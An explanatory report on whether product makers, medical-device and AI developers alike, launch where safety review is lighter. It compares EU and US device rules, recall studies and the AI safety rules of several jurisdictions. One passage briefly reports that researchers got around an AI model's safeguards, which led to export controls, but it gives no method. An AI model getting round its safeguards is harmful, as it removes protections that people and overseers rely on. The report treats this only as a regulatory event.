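# Do AI developers shift deployment to jurisdictions with lighter safety review?

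## What the question means and how products are reviewed before launch

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to launch, test or locate in order to face lighter rules. The term is best known from banking, where a bank can book a loan in whichever country requires it to hold the least capital against that loan. Companies can do the same with any product that governments check for safety before it goes on sale, because governments seldom run the same checks. The maker of a heart valve or a large AI model can usually choose among several markets, and can launch sooner in some than in others.

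The best-measured precedent is medical devices. For many years companies sold devices in Europe well before the United States, and the devices that launched first in Europe later had more safety alerts and recalls. Some AI models, by contrast, have reached Europe late. Whether these are the same behaviour depends on what counts as arbitrage and on what safety review involves in each place.

### Launch order, withholding and relocation

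Arbitrage can take three forms. The mildest is choosing the launch order, where a company sells first in jurisdictions with quick review and applies elsewhere later, perhaps with revenue and user data from the early market. Withholding is a stronger form and means not releasing the product, or one of its features, in a jurisdiction at all. Relocation means moving testing, operations or the company itself to another jurisdiction, as when a self-driving car firm takes its test fleet across a state line.

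Outsiders can't tell for months whether a company has delayed a product or withheld it, and sometimes the company hasn't decided. Relocation is easier to see, but it helps a company avoid rules only when those rules depend on where the work is done. Most product-safety law applies where a product is sold, so a firm that moves its head office from Paris to Texas still faces French rules when it sells in France.

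Launching a product in one place before another is arbitrage only if the developer would have chosen differently had the rules been the same in both places. The rule that made the difference must also be a safety rule.

A company's choice of where to launch can always have motives other than avoiding safety review. A device company may start in Germany because surgeons there want to try the product or because insurers will pay for it. An AI company may start in the United States because its staff and largest customers are there. Safety review means checks of a product's safety that a law or public body requires or arranges before or at launch. It does not include data protection or competition law. If a company keeps an AI assistant out of Europe because it fears a privacy dispute, regulation has affected the launch, but this is not evidence that safety testing drives developers away.

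Researchers can't observe when and where companies would have launched products if the rules were equal, so they rely on indirect evidence. If a jurisdiction tightens its rules and launches there are then delayed, the rules probably contributed. Researchers can also compare products, because arbitrage should be strongest for those whose rules differ most between jurisdictions. Companies also explain their own decisions, but a firm lobbying against a rule has a reason to blame it, so its statements are weaker evidence than its conduct.

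### How the United States reviews medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most low-risk products such as stethoscopes, are exempt from formal evaluation, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review of twenty studies (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012). The rest need an FDA decision before they go on sale, which manufacturers can get in three main ways.

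Most moderate-risk devices in the US, such as CT scanners, go through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and generally does not have to run a clinical trial. Companies have also used this process for devices in the highest risk class, making 342 submissions between 2003 and 2007, of which the FDA cleared 228.

A device with no equivalent on the market cannot use 510(k), and US law puts it in the highest risk class by default, however harmless it is. The de novo route, which Congress added in 1997, lets the maker ask the FDA to place such a device in a lower class if its risk is low or moderate. Once the FDA agrees, later devices can claim equivalence to that one. This matters for AI software because the first program to perform a given diagnostic task may have no equivalent on the market.

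Premarket approval, the strictest route, covers only the highest-risk devices, about 1% of those newly marketed. The maker has to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials, but that evidence can still be limited. Kramer and colleagues describe another group's review of 123 studies behind 78 cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved this way from 2000 to 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised and 14% blinded, and about two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study. About 88% of the main outcomes were surrogates, such as whether a surgeon succeeded in implanting a lead, rather than final outcomes such as death.

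### How Europe reviews medical devices, before and after 2021

Until 2021, European countries regulated medical devices under directives from the 1990s. A device needed a CE mark to be sold anywhere in the European market. For medium- and high-risk devices, the decision was made by a notified body, an accredited and usually private organisation that the maker paid. The maker could choose a notified body in any member state, so there was some room for arbitrage within Europe too.

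The notified body assessed whether the device worked as intended and whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and it required less testing than premarket approval does. For an implant that closes a small hole in the heart in the hope of preventing strokes, evidence that it closed the hole safely could be enough in Europe. The American standard in principle requires evidence that patients go on to have fewer strokes, although the high share of surrogate outcomes suggests that the FDA often accepted weaker evidence. It is hard to say how thin the European evidence was by comparison, because as of 2012 nobody had the data to make the same count for Europe.

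The difference in strictness affected timing mainly for the highest-risk devices. The California Healthcare Institute and the Boston Consulting Group found that 46 devices that went through premarket approval reached Europe about three years before they reached the United States. For 510(k) devices, the American lag averaged about four months and had fallen to 18 days by 2010. In a subset of 105 products for which the FDA wanted no new clinical data, the United States cleared 65 before Europe did. Kramer and colleagues warn that the study's methods are unclear and favor the industry's view, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

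Still, the head start was long where the rules differed most, which could be explained by either arbitrage or slower review at the FDA. If makers applied everywhere on the same day and the FDA took longer to answer, the launch order would reflect the regulators' speed rather than any decision by makers to seek lighter rules.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied in the EU since May 2021, kept the CE mark and the notified bodies but tightened the requirements. Authorities had to reassess every notified body. Makers of implants and other high-risk devices must in most cases run their own clinical investigations, and they can no longer use a competitor's data without a contract that gives them access to it. An expert panel examines the notified body's assessment of certain high-risk devices before they get a certificate. After launch, makers must keep collecting clinical data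 and report regularly on safety.

The MDR also moved much medical software up a risk class. Makers of programs that help doctors with diagnosis could often certify their own products under the directives, but now they generally need a notified body to do it.

The new rules took effect gradually. The EU has extended many certificates issued under the old directives, in some cases to the end of 2027 or 2028, so devices under the old and new rules have been on sale side by side for years. Comparisons of the periods before and after May 2021 need to account for this overlap.

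### AI models in the European Union

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are models that can be used for many tasks. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the companies that provide them since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation. Little of this is the kind of safety review this report is about.

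The Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though this threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers must carry out model evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how safely it behaves, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most of the relevant providers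 have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them one accepted way to show that they comply.

A model does not need anyone's approval before it launches in the EU. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's answer determines only which duties apply.

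The Commission can step in after a model is launched. Its enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with providers since 2025, and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

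Enforcement of the EU AI Act seems to have started gently. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, an account from the compliance firm Nemko Digital, describes requests for information about security but reports no findings against anyone. There is also some doubt about how forcefully the EU AI Office can enforce the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead.

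Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) gives the new deadlines as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Lawfare noted, when the delay was still a proposal, that it does not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers.

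The AI Act's model duties apply to a provider anywhere in the world once its model is available in the EU, whether through an app, a download or a cloud service. A Californian developer therefore can't avoid them by relocating. It would have to withhold the model from the EU, or launch there later to postpone the duties.

### AI models in the United States

No US federal law requires a safety review before an AI model launches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluates unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By May 2026, CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations.

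That spring the government considered a much stronger review. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and had given access only to a limited group of organisations. Jordamøn recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, likened the proposed review to the FDA's approval of drugs. The executive order that followed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much weaker. Developers may choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing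 or preclearance.

Most details of the White House framework are secret. Sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state of the art". Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the other details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August and had not published it by 10 September. Because outsiders cannot read the terms of the review, it is hard to rank it for strictness.

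The voluntary approach has also had one large exception. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access. Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal theory behind the order novel because the department had previously held that remote use of software is not an export.

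In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The United States has no standing rule that requires approval, but the government has at times acted as though one existed.

At the state level, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophe and report serious incidents, but neither makes developers wait for approval. Illinois's S.B. 315 goes further by requiring a third-party evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would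 let Washington block unsafe models*).

### AI models in Britain and China

Britain has no law requiring AI models to be licensed or approved before launch. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models from the leading developers, often before release and sometimes jointly with its American counterpart. Developers take part voluntarily, and the institute can share its findings with them but cannot stop a launch.

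China comes closest to requiring approval. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. Registration is formally a filing, but in practice officials examine the submission, can send it back and may test the model, and the company waits for registration before launching the service. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so only some of it resembles the safety review of a medical device. The measures do not cover research, or services that are not open to the public in mainland China.

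### Which side is lighter

Under the old directives, Europe regulated medical devices less strictly than the United States did, at least the high-risk devices that needed premarket approval. For general-purpose AI models, Europe is usually the stricter of the two. CSIS found, in an analysis that runs to June 2026, that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. US federal testing is voluntary. A developer looking for lighter safety rules, which would once have launched in Europe first, now has more reason to launch there last.

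The reversal has exceptions. Illinois requires an outside evaluation that the text of the AI Act does not, and Anthropic suspended two models because of an order from the US government, not the EU. The stricter side also imposes a different kind of burden. A heart valve could reach American patients late because its maker was waiting for the FDA to decide. A model developer in Europe has legal duties and can be fined, but it doesn't need approval before launch, so any delay must come from compliance work, caution about enforcement, or something unrelated to safety rules.

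## Medical devices launched first in Europe and their later recalls

If Europe's lighter review let weaker devices onto the market before 2021, devices launched there first should have had more safety problems later. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) found that devices launched first in Europe had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of those launched first in the United States. Much of the case for treating devices as a precedent rests on this one study.

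### The 309 devices

Europe had no public register of approved devices, so the researchers built their own list by searching news releases and company filings for devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010 (TechNewsLit, 2016). They found 309, of which 245 were cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological. They then searched public records in the United States, Britain and Germany for recalls, safety notices and software upgrades that fixed a defect. One case involved an automated system for assisting the heart's pumping that stopped without warning. The search ran to January 2016, which gave every device at least five years on the European market.

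The FDA had also approved 206 of the 309 devices, of which 129 reached Europe first and 77 reached the United States first. The other 103 had no American approval. Hwang and colleagues counted these 103 along with the 129 as "Europe-first" devices, for a total of 232. The label is easy to misread. For example, TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* describes all 232 as not yet approved in the United States, although 129 of them had FDA approval.

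Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 US-first devices (14%), a ratio of 1.9. NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* gives the unadjusted ratio as 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.4, although the usual formula produces that interval for a ratio of 1.9. The interval only just excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. At the Europe-first rate, about 21 of the US-first devices would have had an alert or recall, so the comparison depends on roughly ten US-first devices that had neither.

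### How 27% against 14% became 2.9

The adjusted figure is a hazard ratio of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.2. For recalls alone, without the alerts, it is 4.6. Both come from a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until something happens. Whenever a device has its first alert, the method compares that device with all the others that have not had one yet. It assumes that a device's hazard, meaning its rate of trouble at time t, has the form

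h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all devices, and each x is a characteristic of the device, such as whether it launched in Europe first. The researchers estimate each b from the data, and exp(b) is the hazard ratio for that characteristic. A hazard ratio of 2.9 means that at any given time, a Europe-first device with no alert so far was 2.9 times as likely to get one soon as an otherwise similar US-first device.

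The devices were "otherwise alike" only in ways the researchers could measure. They controlled for time, therapeutic category, regulatory pathway and company size. They also included a separate variable for devices approved only in the EU.

The hazard ratio is almost 3, although the share of devices with an alert is only about twice as high in one group as in the other (27% against 14%). A small part of the difference comes from comparing rates instead of shares. Each device can have only one first alert, so a group with a high rate soon has fewer devices left to get one, and its share rises more slowly. If every device had been on the market equally long, the two shares would imply a hazard ratio of about 2.0.

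The adjustments must account for the rest, and an invented example shows how they could. Suppose the only devices are pacemakers and bone screws. Among pacemakers, 15% of the US-first devices and 45% of the Europe-first devices have a recall. Among bone screws, the shares are 5% and 15%. Europe-first devices therefore have triple the risk for both kinds. If pacemakers make up 90% of the US-first devices but only 40% of the Europe-first ones, the overall shares are 14% and 27%. The risk then looks only about double unless devices of the same kind are compared.

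The model's separate variable for Europe-only devices probably matters too. Because of it, the hazard ratio of 2.9 should mainly describe the 129 devices that launched in Europe and later reached the United States, while the raw share of 27% also includes the 103 that never reached the United States. If those 103 had few recorded alerts, they would lower the raw share but not the hazard ratio.

The ratio rose after adjustment, which is somewhat reassuring. It should have fallen if Europe-first devices had looked worse only because they came from small companies or belonged to troublesome categories. But the interval is very wide, and an increase of 40% would fit the data about as well as a sixfold one.

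### Other explanations for the difference

Europe-first devices may simply have been riskier products. The European lead was longest for devices that needed premarket approval, which are the riskiest kind. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that entered the American market between 2008 and 2017. Devices with premarket approval had 2.74 times the recall hazard of those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the hazard for the most serious recalls. This is probably because the devices themselves are riskier, as pacemakers are compared with powered wheelchairs, and because they more often have follow-up studies that can reveal faults, rather than because strict review makes devices dangerous.

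In the American data, the ratio between device types is about as large as the one Hwang and colleagues found for launch order. Their adjustments for category and pathway help but are coarse. For example, a minor revision of a familiar stent and the first valve of its kind are both cardiovascular devices, but a company might well launch the valve first in Europe and the stent in Europe and the United States at the same time.

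The researchers' explanation was that products introduced "earlier in their development cycle" are more likely to cause harm. This only partly conflicts with the idea that lighter review was responsible, because a regulator that requires a large trial also delays the sale, which gives the maker time to find and fix faults. The American rules might therefore have made an immature device safer, but they would not have removed the danger from a device that was inherently unsafe.

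Differences in detection could have made the measured difference too small or too large. The 103 Europe-only devices could not appear in the FDA's recall records, and the researchers searched the records of only two European countries, so they probably missed some problems. Hwang, citing work by the economist Matthew Grennan and colleagues, told TCTMD that European doctors make little use of a device until its trial results are out, which gives them fewer chances to discover faults. Both points suggest that the true difference was larger than the measured one. On the other hand, more faults will be found in a device that attracts more scrutiny, perhaps because it is new and American trials are under way.

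The sample also probably makes the US-first group look too safe, because every device in it had to have a CE mark. This excluded devices that launched and failed in the United States and never went to Europe, but devices that launched and failed in Europe and never reached the United States could still be included. The use of press announcements adds to the uncertainty, because a start-up is likely to announce its first CE mark, while a large American company may not announce one for a product it already sells at home.

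Earlier evidence was even more selective. TechNewsLit reports that in 2012 the FDA published a list of 12 devices sold in Europe that had harmed patients, including breast implants and stents for aneurysms. Because the list covers only failures, it can show that lighter review sometimes goes badly, but not how often.

### What a recall measures

Device companies often "recall" products without taking them back, and may instead correct a label, update software or tell surgeons to watch for a fault. The FDA ranks recalls by how much harm the fault could do. According to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026), class I covers a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and class II generally covers temporary or reversible harm. Manufacturers themselves started between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, so a careful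 company that acts on the first few complaints can have a worse recall record than a careless one.

A recall also depends on someone noticing the problem. Kramer and colleagues give the example of the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic recalled it in October 2007, three years after approval, because too many of the wires were breaking. By then the FDA had received 679 reports about the wire without identifying a specific problem. Doctors had drawn attention to the fractures by publishing a series of cases three months before the recall.

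Safety notices can increase because manufacturers report more problems, even if devices haven't become more dangerous. In Britain, the number of notices from manufacturers rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. If devices had become twelve times as dangerous in those four years, the regulator would probably have issued more alerts too.

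American reporting is better organised, but it also has serious gaps. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of "summary reports", in which companies bundle incidents together instead of reporting each one. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended its programme for these reports, but it kept allowing them through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of the summary reports, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. In 38%, the company entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. Regulators and researchers rely on such reports to find the faults that lead to recalls.

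Even accurate recall counts can mislead if they ignore how many devices came through each regulatory route. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had more recalls per device than those with 510(k) clearance, after allowing for time on the market. Devices with 510(k) clearance accounted for 80 of the 113 high-risk American recalls between 2005 and 2009, but that doesn't show the route is more dangerous, because far more devices use it. In Dubin and colleagues' study, about 99% of devices had come through 510(k).

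### The industry's comparison of Europe and the United States

The best-known evidence on the other side also lacks a denominator, which is its main weakness. In *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011) estimated that Europe and the United States each had about 21 serious recalls a year between 2005 and 2009, and concluded that earlier access in Europe did not seem to have reduced safety. All three worked at the Boston Consulting Group, and AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, paid for the study.

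Davis and colleagues had to estimate the European figure. National authorities had sent the European Commission 1,412 reports of major safety issues, and the researchers examined 849 notices and alerts, which they treated as part of that total. They left out diagnostic tests and radiology, judged the severity of the rest by the FDA's definitions, and used the FDA's class whenever the same recall appeared in American records. This left 63 serious recalls, which they multiplied by 1.66 to account for the unexamined reports, giving 105 over five years. The American figure, 21.2 a year, came from Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota.

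Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare recall rates, because nobody knew how many devices were on sale in Europe. The scaling factor assumes that the unexamined reports resembled the examined ones. Of the 63 European recalls, 23 also appear in the American records as class I recalls, so some of the similarity comes from counting the same defects in both regions.

But even a perfect count would not contradict Hwang and colleagues. Suppose a faulty valve launches in Germany in 2005 and in the United States in 2008, and its maker recalls it everywhere in 2009. It adds one recall to each total, even though it is the kind of Europe-first device that the later study identified. Equal totals are some evidence against the idea that Europe was full of dangerous devices that never reached the United States, but they are little evidence about the effect of launch order.

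### Devices that don't work

Recalls can also miss the harm from a device that works as designed but doesn't help patients. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) comes closer to measuring this harm. It uses assessments of new hospital procedures that Austria's health ministry requests from a research institute before agreeing to pay for them. The study compared what was known about heart and vascular devices at their European launch with what the FDA had when it made its decision. It covered ten procedures and 27 devices with a CE mark.

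Only seven of the 27 devices also had American approval, which had come three to seven years after the CE mark. For four others, either the FDA had refused approval or the American application or trial had stopped because of doubts about safety or effectiveness. The evidence at the European launch was usually a case series without a control group or a small randomised trial, while the FDA mostly had larger randomised trials. For instance, when the Austrian institute first assessed heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, it found ten case series with 8 to 86 patients each. The FDA approved one such valve, the SAPIEN XT, in 2014 based on a trial with 560 patients.

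Symplicity, a catheter treatment for high blood pressure, received its CE mark in 2008 after a small safety study. In 2014, a 535-patient trial for the FDA failed to show that it worked as intended. European hospitals had been able to offer the invasive procedure for six years by then, and a count of recalls would not capture this failure. Watchman, an implant that closes off a pouch in the heart where clots form, was on sale in Europe from 2005, but the FDA rejected it in 2009 over safety concerns. After further trials, the FDA approved Watchman in 2015 and a redesigned Symplicity in 2023. Earlier approval in Europe also gave patients who needed a SAPIEN XT heart valve access to it four years before Americans.

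The Austrian comparison probably makes Europe look better than it was. Wild and colleagues did not have access to the evidence the notified bodies had reviewed, so they assumed it was the same evidence the Austrian institute had one to three years later. Some of that evidence may not have existed when the device got its CE mark. CORE-MD's *Lack of published evidence for high risk medical devices in Europe*, which covers 308 trials reported between 2000 and 2021, reports weaker evidence. None of the devices reviewed had a published randomised trial by the date of their European launch, and 30% had no published trial of any kind, before or after launch.

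This is partly because many makers did not have to run trials. A French Senate report, cited in *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe*, found that 90% of the devices on the French market had received their CE mark by showing equivalence to another device. But even for new kinds of product, trial results often went unpublished. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of their 309 devices as major innovations, such as the first device of a new class or one for a new group of patients. They found published results from the pivotal trial, the main test of whether a device works, for only 37. A year after approval, results were in print for just 7%.

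### Whether stricter review prevents recalls

If weak evidence before launch leads to recalls after it, the same pattern should appear within the United States, where some devices win premarket approval on much better trials than others. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum*. They took 193 high-risk devices that the FDA had approved through its strictest route between 2014 and 2023 and followed them to July 2025. By then, 68 (35%) had had a serious recall and 20 (10%) a class I recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).

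Mooghali and colleagues found no major, consistent link between serious recalls and the characteristics of the devices, their trials or their regulatory history. This counts against the idea that better trials mean fewer recalls. The median pivotal trial followed patients for only six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval, so even a well-designed trial would often have ended before the fault appeared.

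Class I recalls, the most serious kind, were an exception. A third of devices approved on a trial with no control group had one, compared with 12% where the trial used an older or outside control group and 6% where it used a control group studied at the same time. One would expect this pattern if weak trials let dangerous devices through, but only 20 devices in the study had a class I recall, so it could easily look different in another sample. MedTech Dive covered an earlier study of heart devices in which recalled products often had little clinical evidence behind them. Devices that stay on the market often have little evidence too, so this finding doesn't show much without a comparison group.

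The American result also can't settle the question about Europe, because all 193 devices had passed the FDA's strictest review. Differences in evidence among them may be much smaller than the difference between a typical premarket approval and a typical CE mark under the old directives. The FDA may also ask for better trials when it has concerns about a device, which would hide some of the benefit of good trials. Still, the study makes it less likely that a gap in trial evidence explains all of the 2.9 figure. The 35% share of serious recalls is higher than the 27% of Europe-first devices with any alert or recall in the earlier study, which is another reason not to compare raw recall figures between studies.

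### Did makers choose Europe to avoid the FDA?

Hwang and colleagues recorded when regulators approved each device, but not when its maker applied or why. Their data can therefore show that launch order predicts later safety problems, but not that companies sought lighter review. How much earlier the devices launched in Europe is more informative about companies' motives.

In their data, the median gap between the two approvals was one month for devices that went through 510(k) and 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. These gaps are close to the industry figures that Kramer and colleagues distrusted, so evidence for the pattern no longer depends on the industry figures. However, OrthoBuzz (2016) points out that the FDA approved orthopaedic devices faster than Europe did. Very few orthopaedic devices need premarket approval (24 of the 5,399 that Dubin and colleagues counted),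 so Europe's rules offered their makers less of an advantage.

Figures from Ralph Jugo, a consultant whose work Kramer and colleagues reviewed, suggest that slow review at the FDA accounted for less than half of Europe's lead. Jugo looked at 42 applications for premarket approval from 2002 to 2007. Europe and the FDA both approved 23 of the devices. Europe was first every time, and its average lead was 3.5 years. The FDA's review took 1.4 years on average, so if the agency had answered every application on the day it arrived, Europe would still have been about two years ahead. That figure is approximate because Jugo estimated some of the European dates and the averages cover slightly different sets of devices.

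Makers must therefore have applied to the FDA well after they applied in Europe, most likely because they were still running the trials the FDA wanted. Most of this gap would have disappeared if the rules had been equal, so it counts as arbitrage, though of the mildest kind. All 23 devices eventually went through the FDA's strictest review, so the gap doesn't mean that the companies were trying to avoid the agency. Selling in Europe in the meantime was legal and brought in money.

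The FDA refused seven of the devices Jugo studied, for reasons that included flawed trials, no clear benefit and persistent safety concerns. Five of the seven were already approved in Europe. Jugo found no safety problems with these five in French, German or British reports and concluded that Europe was faster without being riskier. But the value of the FDA's caution is hard to judge from five devices and patchy reporting systems, and a device that the FDA refuses for lack of benefit may never cause a reportable incident.

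Deliberate avoidance of American review is a more plausible explanation for the devices that never reached the United States. These make up a third of the sample in Hwang and colleagues' study. In the Austrian study, 12 of 27 devices had neither American approval nor permission for an American trial. The approval records don't show whether a maker judged that its product would fail the FDA's review, was a small European firm with no plans to sell abroad, or meant to apply later.

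## Economic models of where a firm launches first

Whether a company gains by launching first under the lighter regime depends on how much earlier it can sell there and what a failure would cost. Suppose it can either launch everywhere on the day it satisfies the stricter regulator, or launch in the lighter market m months sooner. Its gain from going early is

gain = m × π − q × (C + D)

Launching m months early in the lighter market is profitable if q is below m × π / (C + D), where π is the monthly profit in that market and q is the extra probability of a serious failure there because of the early launch. C is the cost of that failure in the lighter market, including recalls, compensation and lost customers. D is the profit lost in the stricter market, where regulators and buyers will also hear about the failure.

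The hardest term to measure is q. The hazard ratio of 2.9 for devices launched first in Europe can't directly replace q, because some of those devices may have been riskier regardless of where they launched.

### A three-year lead and a ten-week lead

The amounts in these examples are invented. A device maker can launch in Europe, where review was lighter under the old directives, 36 months before it can launch in the United States. It earns €1 million a month there, so the head start is worth €36 million. A serious failure would cost €20 million in Europe and €100 million in lost American profit. If launching early adds 10 percentage points to the chance of failure, the expected cost is €12 million and the company comes out €24 million ahead. Waiting is the better choice only if launching early adds more than 30 points.

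For an AI model, the United States is usually the lighter market. Suppose the lead is ten weeks, close to the 71-day delay before one AI model reached the EU, and the developer earns $10 million a week in the United States. The head start is worth $100 million. If a failure again costs ten years of profit in the lighter market, the loss is now $5.2 billion. An added failure risk of 10 percentage points would cost $520 million, far more than the developer gains, and the developer would break even at only 1.9 points. But ten weeks of extra checks may not reduce the risk by even that much, and rivals may replace the model within a year, so the developer could still sensibly refuse to wait.

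In the AI example, the formula explains why a developer launches early in the United States but not why it launches late in Europe, because EU law doesn't make it wait for approval. If European profit is $2 million a week, a ten-week delay costs $20 million, so it pays only if it saves more than that in rushed compliance work and expected fines. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, so the delay would pay for itself if it made that fine about 3.3 percentage points less likely. Early enforcement has been light, so it isn't obvious that a delay would save that much.

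### The race to the bottom

The formula treats the rules as fixed, but governments can change them. A government that loosens its review lets firms launch sooner and may hope for investment and jobs in return. If its neighbours then loosen their own rules to compete, all of these governments can end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. This race to the bottom requires both that firms move towards lighter rules and that governments loosen their rules to attract them.

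Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, notes that shipowners register a disproportionate share of large ships in a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid expensive safety requirements. Nussbaum expects AI to be harder to control than ships because data and software cross borders easily. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 article from the United Nations University, also warns that developers may move to places with fewer restrictions. Neither source offers data on AI developers that have done so.

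The comparison with ships is doubtful, because a developer that sells in the EU can't escape the AI Act by registering elsewhere. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that races to the bottom occur where firms can choose among many jurisdictions, but that AI developers' choice is limited by their managers, their shareholders and their need to do business in major markets. The theory therefore fits rules about where developers train or test their systems better than rules about what they sell.

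The history of medical devices doesn't look like a race to the bottom either. Europe, which had the lighter review, tightened its rules in 2021. The United States moved somewhat the other way with the 21st Century Cures Act, which encouraged more reliance on data collected after approval. One reason governments didn't compete harder may be that patients harmed by weak device review mostly live in the country that chose it.

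More of the harm from AI may fall abroad, because someone could use a model released in one country to attack computers in another. A government may therefore get most of the benefit of attracting a developer while bearing only part of the risk, which should give it a stronger incentive to loosen its rules than it had with devices. The United States withdrew several AI safety measures in January 2025, and the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The theory would predict both decisions, but governments also loosen rules because they have changed their minds about the costs, and neither decision shows that developers had moved or were about to.

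### The Brussels effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, predicted nearly the opposite, that companies selling worldwide may follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, had this effect on a highly international industry, but EU metal regulation did not, because few metal firms sold across regions.

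Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate well and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. It must also be impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied and extended these conditions using the draft AI Act, before the EU had agreed any duties for general-purpose models.

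Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and one estimate they cite is 22%. Few large developers would permanently give up a market of that size, but about four-fifths of sales are elsewhere, so they could spread the cost of a second version over a lot of revenue. The EU has also shown that it is willing to set stricter rules than the United States. Its regulatory capacity is less certain, given doubts about the AI Office's staff and budget.

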